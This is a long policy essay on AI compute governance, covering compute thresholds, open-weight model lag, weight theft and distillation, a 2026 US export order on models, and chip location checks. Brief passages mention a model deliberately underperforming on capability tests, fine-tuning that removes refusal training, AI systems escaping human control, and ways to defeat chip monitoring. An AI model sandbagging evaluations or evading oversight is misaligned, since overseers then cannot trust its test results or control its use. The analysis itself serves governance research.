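Suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP and a group has eight H100 chips. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year, so *F* is 1,000. If the group's budget stays the same and a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years, *u* is about 1.4. With *g* = 3, the gap shrinks 4.2-fold each year, from 1,000 to 238, then 57, 13 and 3, and closes after about 4.8 years. With *g* = 60, it closes after 1.6 years.

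The table gives the number of years for other values, with *u* still at 1.4:

| Yearly fall in needs (*g*) | Gap of 100 | Gap of 1,000 | Gap of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Better enforcement delays the group less when methods improve quickly. Cutting its chips to a tenth adds 1.6 years at *g* = 3 but only about six months at *g* = 60.

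In the terms of the Stanford supercomputer study, the group's compute is the lower bound of controllability and the compute the capability requires is the upper bound. If methods never improved, cheaper hardware would take about 20 years to close a thousandfold gap between them. Officials in the 1990s mainly had to track the rising lower bound, but with AI the gap closes mostly because the upper bound is falling.

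The formula favours the group by assuming that it has the necessary data and skill, and that it learns of new methods as soon as anyone else does. If the leading laboratories keep a method secret for a year, that may delay the group by about a year. The example also counts a whole year of the group's compute, so the training run could take another year after the gap closes. The compute needed can't fall by the same factor forever, though nobody knows how low it can go.

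Other assumptions favour the government. A group that doubles its spending every year has a *u* of 2.8, which closes the thousandfold gap in 3.2 years at *g* = 3. A smuggler might get many more than eight chips.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that as the compute needed falls, a government that banned training above some threshold would have to keep lowering the threshold at the data centres it monitored, and would also have to find and monitor smaller and smaller clusters. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through compute would probably be infeasible. Barnett rates this kind of erosion as almost impossible to reverse, because a published training method, like a published cipher, stays available.

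### The largest developers gain too

An improvement in compute efficiency helps the companies with the most chips as well as small groups. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which everyone gets better performance for the same investment. The performance effect keeps the largest developers ahead, because by the time a smaller developer can afford a capability, the largest ones have a better one.

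The leaders' advantage in compute may even grow, because the training compute of notable models has doubled about every six months, while the example group's compute doubles every two years.

How much this lead helps depends on the danger. With hacking, defenders with better models may find and fix software flaws before attackers with older models can exploit them. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere. In that case the lead provides warning, because the large developers can discover the danger first. The formula gives a rough idea of how long everyone else then has to prepare. At a factor of 10 a year, that's about two and a half years for a group with a thousandth of their compute.

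### Gains that appear only at scale

The formula applies the same *g* to everyone, which may overstate the gains for small groups. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small modern model to see how much compute each one saved. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

The main exception was the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team estimated that the switch gave a 352-fold efficiency gain, out of a total of 3,360-fold since 2012. At 10¹⁶ FLOP,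 the total might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

This offers limited protection, because one H100 can perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 25 seconds. The group with eight chips has several times the 2023 budget in the extrapolation, so it would get the Transformer's full benefit. It would miss out only on a method whose gains begin well above 10²³ FLOP.

The LSTMs in the experiments also used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation to more than 100,000 times beyond the data. Still, if large gains depend on scale, a country that can't build large clusters will have trouble both discovering and using the next such method.

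### What it takes to find a new method

A limit on compute could slow algorithmic progress directly, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into the paper that introduced each of 36 innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in a little over a day. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a whole model.

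Even capping each project at either the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of these discoveries. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

These figures understate how much compute research takes, because they leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical one in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Caps at that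 level could slow progress, and would be a hundredth to a tenth of the compute developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

But a small group can rely on discoveries that other people publish. Taking away its chips reduces *u* and increases *F*, but has almost no effect on *g*. To slow *g*, a government would have to restrict the leading laboratories' research or stop them from sharing it. The history of encryption suggests that preventing sharing would be difficult.

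### Special data in place of compute

For a narrow task, a small model may need very little compute if it has the right data. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, give the example of UniLSeg, a model that outlines objects in pictures. This skill can be used for anything from assessing damaged buildings to choosing targets. UniLSeg has 170 million parameters and scored 81.7 on a standard test, compared with 73.4 for Google's PaliGemma, which has 3 billion. Researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter version of the Llama 2 language model to answer questions using documents, and it outperformed GPT-3.5, a generally much stronger model.

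Gupta and colleagues conclude that thresholds based on FLOP or parameter count miss risky models, and that regulators should look at models and data together. They also say that a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about designing a chemical weapon.

These examples don't show that small models can replace large ones in general. Parameters are only part of training compute, and the Llama model had already been through compute-intensive general training before anyone specialised it. A compute threshold may still be a reasonable guide to broad ability. But some dangerous abilities are narrow, and a narrow model like AlphaFold 2 can take less compute to train than eight H100s provide in a year. For an ability like that, *F* may be below 1 from the start, in which case a limit on compute wouldn't delay it. The scarce input may instead be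 data that its owner hasn't released.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The value of *g* could rise if AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues modelled when this would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For progress to become self-sustaining, each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold, but the estimate is rough and the effect has been growing.

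Records of finished work also suggest that AI is helping. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, completed very demanding tasks on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. This is a single project, and its contributors probably use AI more than most programmers.

Progress can shorten the time a control lasts even if it isn't self-sustaining. If *g* started at 3 and doubled every year, a thousandfold gap would close in about 3.1 years instead of 4.8.

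A shortage of chips could prevent such a rapid rise, because AI researchers need chips to run on and more for their experiments. A July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI argues that even millions of AI researchers might struggle to divide up the work and combine the results. The companies with the most chips could run the most AI researchers, so they would probably make most of the discoveries. How quickly those discoveries helped a group with eight H100s would depend on whether the companies could keep them secret.

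## What happens to compute controls once a model is trained

A group with eight H100 chips doesn't have to wait for training to get cheaper if it can obtain a model someone else has trained. A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a computer can copy it like any other file. Controls on chips can make a model expensive to train, but they do little to stop people from copying it afterwards.

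### Many chips to train, a few to run

According to Barnett, the weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second office connection could transfer it in a little over two hours. Some newer models are larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to a Korean news report (송, 2026, *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*). At 4 bits per parameter, a common compressed format, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes.

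Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights to fit in the chips' memory. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total. Amazon's Ergo, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) rates the best American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 550 gigabytes, so a group with eight H100s could run it with little memory to spare. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 18 H100s.

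Training needs so many more chips because it involves far more arithmetic. It takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, and developers train on trillions of tokens. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Ergo uses only 55 billion of its parameters at a time, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use as much compute as about 900 billion such answers.

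Copying also makes a mistake hard to undo. Barnett points out that if a developer trained a catastrophically dangerous model and then deleted it, the developer's government might be unable to prove to other governments that every copy was gone.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The simplest way to get a model is to download one whose weights its developer has released. To measure how long people have to wait for an open-weight model that matches a closed one, Raschka finds the first day that a publicly available closed model scored as high as the open-weight model on an index of many benchmarks. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, it was 64 days behind. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

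Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several similar measurements, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of hacking ability. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some of which have private questions.

| Source | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
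| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
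| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The shortest estimates may understate the lag because developers tune their models for public benchmarks. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released in most of 2025.

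A group with a thousandth of the compute a capability requires might have to wait 1.6 to 4.8 years to train such a model itself. An open-weight release cuts that wait to months, because a company with far more chips trains the model and gives it away. Keeping chips from the small group then makes much less difference. Chip controls might still lengthen the wait by slowing the Chinese laboratories that release many of the best open-weight models. But Amazon, which faces no such controls, had a model that was further behind than the one from Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, so a shortage of chips isn't the only thing that determines how far behind a model is.

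In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run smaller models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer because of tuning for benchmarks.

AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The lag may be too short for organisations that are slow to install updates. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

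### Theft, distillation and further training

A thief could copy a closed model instead of waiting for someone to release an equivalent. After Pakistan obtained stolen Dutch enrichment know-how, it still had to build a plant and enrich uranium. Stolen model weights are already the finished product, so the thief needs only enough chips to run them. The theft might also go unnoticed, since the owner still has the original file.

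In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without needing the stronger model's weights. This still takes chips, but it passes on some of the capabilities that the stronger model's developer used a great deal of compute to achieve.

American laboratories complained about distillation throughout 2026. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Anthropic repeated its accusations against Chinese companies and strengthened its defences, that OpenAI published its first report on its countermeasures, and that the FBI, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency CISA also took action. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the improvement in its earlier K3 model and credited original work on the model's design.

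佘 argues that K3.1 Pro counts in Moonshot's favour, because the company improved its model even after Anthropic strengthened its defences. That is some evidence against the claim that Chinese progress depends entirely on distillation. But Moonshot could have collected answers earlier or from other companies' models, so the improvement doesn't show how much distillation contributed. Regulators would struggle to find out. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check whether developers had used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a compute threshold.

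Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, takes little compute because it uses little text. Training a model of Ergo's design on 10 million more tokens would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed could do this in under 20 minutes, although training needs more memory than running the model does.

According to AISI, a user who has a model's weights can often easily reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The effect of leaving dangerous data out of the original training generally lasts longer. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model, but it can't do any of these once people have their own copies.

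### What chips still limit

Running a copied model still requires chips. A laboratory with 100,000 H100s could fill 12,500 eight-chip servers and run Ergo on all of them, while the small group could run it on one. Each server can handle several conversations at once, so the laboratory could handle about 12,500 times as many as the group.

How much this difference protects people depends on what an attacker wants to do. If one good answer could help someone make a pathogen, a single copy of the model may be enough. Attacking thousands of networks at once takes many copies, and so does replacing a large staff of AI researchers. Barnett is especially worried about models that can automate AI research, because running them could speed up algorithmic progress. A country or company with few chips would get less of this benefit even if it stole the best model.

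Answering faster also takes more compute. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot sells a version of K3.1 Pro that answers two to three times as fast, at twice the price for most tokens. The price is probably higher because serving each customer faster means fewer customers can share the same chips.

Longer reasoning also takes more compute, but models often do better when they can use more tokens. AISI lets models use up to 100 million tokens on a simulated attack against a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the makers' advertised prices, using all 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would cost $1.19 but did worse.

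A small group could afford many attempts at these prices, and the prices are falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a $46 run would cost $5 to $9 after one year. The study attributes the fall to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms, so prices have probably fallen faster than the compute needed.

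Running models for millions of customers is still expensive. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That figure includes training, but answering customers alone requires a large number of chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a country uses AI, even if they can't stop it from obtaining a particular model.

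### Why training thresholds become less reliable

A training compute threshold counts operations once, before release, so it excludes the compute that users later spend on longer reasoning, which can make up for a smaller training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a model could have a dangerous ability while staying well below the thresholds in European and Californian law.

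If the smaller model needs a million tokens of reasoning to match an answer that the larger one gives in 1,000, and it uses 55 billion parameters per token, each long answer takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations. The compute saved by training the smaller model is enough for about 900 million of these answers. Someone who needs a few hundred answers would therefore use far less compute in total with the smaller model, while a company answering billions of questions would use less by training the larger one.

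Ansari found that the EU's threshold, the revoked American reporting rule and Britain's emerging code all do not count the compute used to run models. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning or expanding an existing model, or by reusing parts of one.

Epoch AI's data shows that a model trained with less compute than the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can now score about as high as GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it scored 148. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier, with about 11 times as much training compute, though Epoch AI considers its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error.

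Ansari still thinks thresholds are useful as a first screen for models that might be dangerous. But they don't restrict someone who downloads a finished model.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the US government began to control access to models directly. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm called it unprecedented to apply export controls both to AI models and to providing access to them.

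*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that a rule about foreigners led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, including American customers, because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. Export rules on encryption had a similar effect on Americans who downloaded Netscape's free browser in the 1990s.

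The Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply some trusted partners, then withdrew the letter on 30 June, lifting the export restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision followed an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Diversion is also the department's main worry about AI chips. By 1 July, customers around the world could use Fable 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

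The order worked quickly because Anthropic had never released the weights. Customers used the models over the internet, so they depended on the company for every answer. If Anthropic had published the weights, the Commerce Department could not have recalled them.

Even a permanent ban might not have kept Fable 5's general abilities scarce for long. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released less than five months after the Commerce Department's letter, outscored Fable 5 on Raschka's index. But the government's concern was security, and open-weight models have generally been further behind on hacking than on general ability, so a ban might have kept Fable 5's hacking abilities scarce for longer than the index suggests.

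### Is this a licensing system?

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law journal, argued on 8 June that the administration couldn't lawfully have required permits under the order anyway, because the order cited no law allowing it. It predicted that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers instead.

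OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The company said this shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) writes that the restricted release answered the question of whether the government was singling out Anthropic.

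Critics with different politics concluded that the framework was effectively mandatory. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration had reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

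"Licensing" fairly describes the effect in June, since two companies couldn't release their best models widely without official approval. But a normal licensing law would specify in advance which models need approval and how to get it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected mainly to the lack of such rules, calling the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". It noted that Anthropic itself thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases. OpenAI held back without a formal order, as Planet did with its satellite images.

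RANE raised another objection, warning that the measures could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. The restrictions ended too soon to test this, but the short lag between closed and open-weight models makes it plausible that some customers would switch.

Open-weight models are a harder legal problem. According to an article in Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions over Chinese models are "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

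Publishing weights also raises the free speech question from the encryption cases. Those cases concerned source code, which people can read, whereas a list of trillions of parameters means almost nothing to them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but still recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system.

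## How compute controls could be built to last, or to be replaced

Governments can do little to restrict a model once its weights are public, so most proposals for compute governance aim to act earlier. Some researchers want tight control over chips and training before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous model. Others expect every control to fail eventually and want to use the time the controls provide to prepare. A third group doubts that the number of operations in a training run is a good indicator of how dangerous the model is.

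### Control early and tightly

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decide they need to. Barnett wants governments to remain able to carry out the plan in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the plan, governments would ban training runs that use more than a set number of operations. To enforce the ban, they would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory to those sites. They would also restrict research that makes the ban easier to get around, and let other countries check their compliance. People could keep using existing models.

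The draft treaty sets the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Eighty H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would reach that total in a year, so inspectors would have to look for clusters as small as ten ordinary AI servers. The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training.

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose this option and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

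| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | – |
| Training threshold | – | Training spreads across small sites; research limits fail | Algorithms improve; new methods need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | – | – | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can operate by itself |
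| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | – |

Barnett argues that governments should act now because nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed. Under his proposals, new chips would have location checks that owners can't switch off. Small buyers would rent computing power instead of owning chips, and chip-making equipment would go only to countries likely to accept inspections. Developers would have to report serious incidents, their stocks of hardware and their models' capabilities.

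Barnett considers the present burden of these steps relatively small. That is plausible for reporting, but less so for the limits on sales, which would make chip companies lose customers and leave universities dependent on cloud companies. The full plan would be much more burdensome. Governments might have to track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. If rival countries didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch off their chips and lose the use of existing models too.

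The historical record supports the plan's approach to chips. Controls lasted longest on scarce machines and materials, especially when users continued to need the supplier. Renting creates that kind of dependence. The H5N1 papers also show the problem with waiting, since nobody had set up a system for restricted access in advance.

The limits on research have less support. American officials failed to control cryptography research in the 1970s. The biologists' pause before Asilomar worked, but it was temporary and involved a small group that agreed to it. Barnett points out that few people can currently advance the frontier of AI, so a government would struggle to recruit them in secret. That obstacle would disappear if AI systems could do the research.

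Acting before the evidence is clear may also guard against something that never happens, as NIH seems to have done with its pooled genetic data. This is a reason to start with measures that are easy to undo, such as chip tracking.

### Control as a way to buy time

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government for tools to slow the development of automated AI research. Porteous and Kaplan accept that worldwide limits may be useful for now, but they expect "targeted denial" to work better in the long term. Under this approach, companies would check who their customers are, refuse to serve known threats and monitor how people use the models. The precedent is the Pentagon's decision to jam GPS in one region instead of degrading it everywhere.

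One weakness of the comparison is that a jammer blocks all receivers in an area, no matter who owns them, but a company can refuse a customer only if the model runs on computers the company controls. It can't cut off someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model. Porteous and Kaplan concede that more than a dozen laboratories are not far behind the leaders.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), Toner argues for buying time in a way that doesn't depend on controlling access forever. Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at whichever models are the most advanced at the time and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so a government can keep track of the few organisations that can afford them, whereas a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. Toner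 compares the falling cost to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

Toner calls the time between a dangerous capability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments can lengthen it by delaying the capability's spread or by predicting the capability sooner. Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short if AI advances very quickly, and doesn't expect this strategy to work as well against AI systems that escape human control. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim likewise expected compute controls to give defenders some years, which they would have to use to prepare.

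Earlier controls gave the government time to act, but Congress largely wasted that time in the case of face search, and the Pentagon seems to have moved slowly on GPS until President Clinton set a deadline.

In 1997 the Defense and Transportation Departments agreed to hold back an improvement to civilian GPS, the broadcast of its code on a second frequency, until a new military capability was working. A condition like this keeps a control from lapsing before its replacement is ready. But an agency that likes the control could delay the replacement indefinitely, so it also helps to set a final date.

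### What would have to be ready

Suppose a company tests a new closed model in January and finds that it can break into the control systems of a typical water utility. The company lets only vetted customers use this ability. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind on hacking, so suppose that one with the same ability comes out in July. By then:

1. The utilities need a list of every device that outsiders can reach, and should have disconnected those that don't need a connection.
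2. Their suppliers need to have used the closed model to look for flaws, and to have fixed the serious ones.
3. The utilities need to be able to install an urgent fix within days, because an attacker can use a model to turn the published fix into an attack.
4. Their staff need to have practised running the plant by hand and restoring its computers from backups.

These steps apply Toner's broader suggestions of training critical infrastructure operators, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning for recovery.

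Now suppose some of the equipment is too old to fix, and replacing it takes 18 months. The utilities would finish a year after the open-weight release. To close that gap, they would have to start a year earlier, which would be possible only if tests of weaker models had given enough warning. Otherwise, the government would have to delay the release by a year or accept that some plants would be vulnerable. Export controls on chips would help only if they slowed the laboratory releasing the model.

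To test whether the utilities were ready, a government could let a trusted team attack a sample of them with the closed model. If most of the attacks succeeded in June, officials would know that July was too soon.

### Is compute worth counting?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, and that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over some other number. Better data and training methods also let small models beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

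That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large model trained on little. But Hooker's general point has held up, since Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, apparently with far less training compute.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but reply that Hooker misunderstands what a threshold is for. They think it should be a first filter to identify which models regulators should examine, and the examination should determine what precautions the developer must take. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it easily before training starts. European law works roughly this way, since a company whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

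Under this defence, the examination can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but nobody examines a dangerous model that the filter misses. The first filter's threshold should therefore be set low, which favours 10²⁵ over 10²⁶, although regulators would then have more models to examine.

The defence also doesn't cover the ban in the draft treaty. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too poor a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The treaty's drafters would use it that way because they see no better measure available before training. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that making developers register large models would do little harm, and that compute and cost may be the only workable criteria until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

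### Thresholds revised on a schedule

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler want regulators to consider revising the threshold at least every couple of months.

Regular reviews would have helped with the limit on satellite images of Israel, which lagged years behind what foreign satellites offered. They wouldn't have been enough for the supercomputer limits. The United States revised those repeatedly, and they still stopped covering the weapons work that had justified them.

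It isn't clear whether a compute threshold should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but the growing number of small developers above it is a reason to raise it, as is evidence that the models it covers are harmless. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶, while Anthropic wants American rules to start at 10²⁵.

Hooker would avoid this argument by examining the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on several measures of risk. The European Union's poverty line similarly moves with the median income. Heim and Koessler mention another automatic rule, which would set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model.

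A threshold that rises automatically with the compute used by the leading models can stop covering a fixed danger. Suppose the threshold is set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. If that model took 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a dangerous capability also needs 10²⁵ FLOP today. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, the threshold will be 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. If the compute needed for the capability falls tenfold each year, it will by then be 10²³ FLOP, or 1,600 times below the threshold.

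*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that would instead lower the compute threshold over time. An expert panel would track how much compute models need to reach given scores on a broad set of tests, and lower the threshold when a model reaches those scores with less. The threshold would then match a fixed level of capability more closely, but it would also cover more and more small developers.

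### Triggers based on tested capability

A government could instead base duties on what a model can do. This would address the main flaw of MTOPS, which did not measure how well a computer could do a particular job. It would also cover small specialised models that a compute threshold misses.

Tests can find a dangerous ability only once a model exists, and by then the developer has a file that someone could steal. The biosecurity board had the same problem with the H5N1 papers, which it reviewed after the scientists had made the viruses.

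Tests can also show much more easily that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A different prompt or further training may bring out an ability the testers missed, and Heim and Koessler warn that a company or the model itself might underperform on purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that countries could agree to keep models below a certain score on tests of AI research ability, but accepts that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. Longer reasoning adds to the difficulty, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a rule accounting for it would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model.

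Testing takes skilled staff too. The European Union gained the power to demand access to leading models on 2 August 2026, with an evaluation unit of 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 165 models exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028 and the unit doesn't grow, each employee will have four or five to evaluate. Using compute to choose which models to test first would help, as Heim and Koessler essentially propose.

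### Chip registries and location checks

A registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. In the interview, Heim suggested starting with everyone who holds more than 5,000 chips. Inspectors could count the chips immediately if countries gave them access, but visiting every site would take many staff, so under several proposals the chips would report their own location.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a chip's location could be checked. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres and can't be in mainland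 China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be slow. Anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require checks on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the checks. The department could choose location signals or "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move things beforehand.

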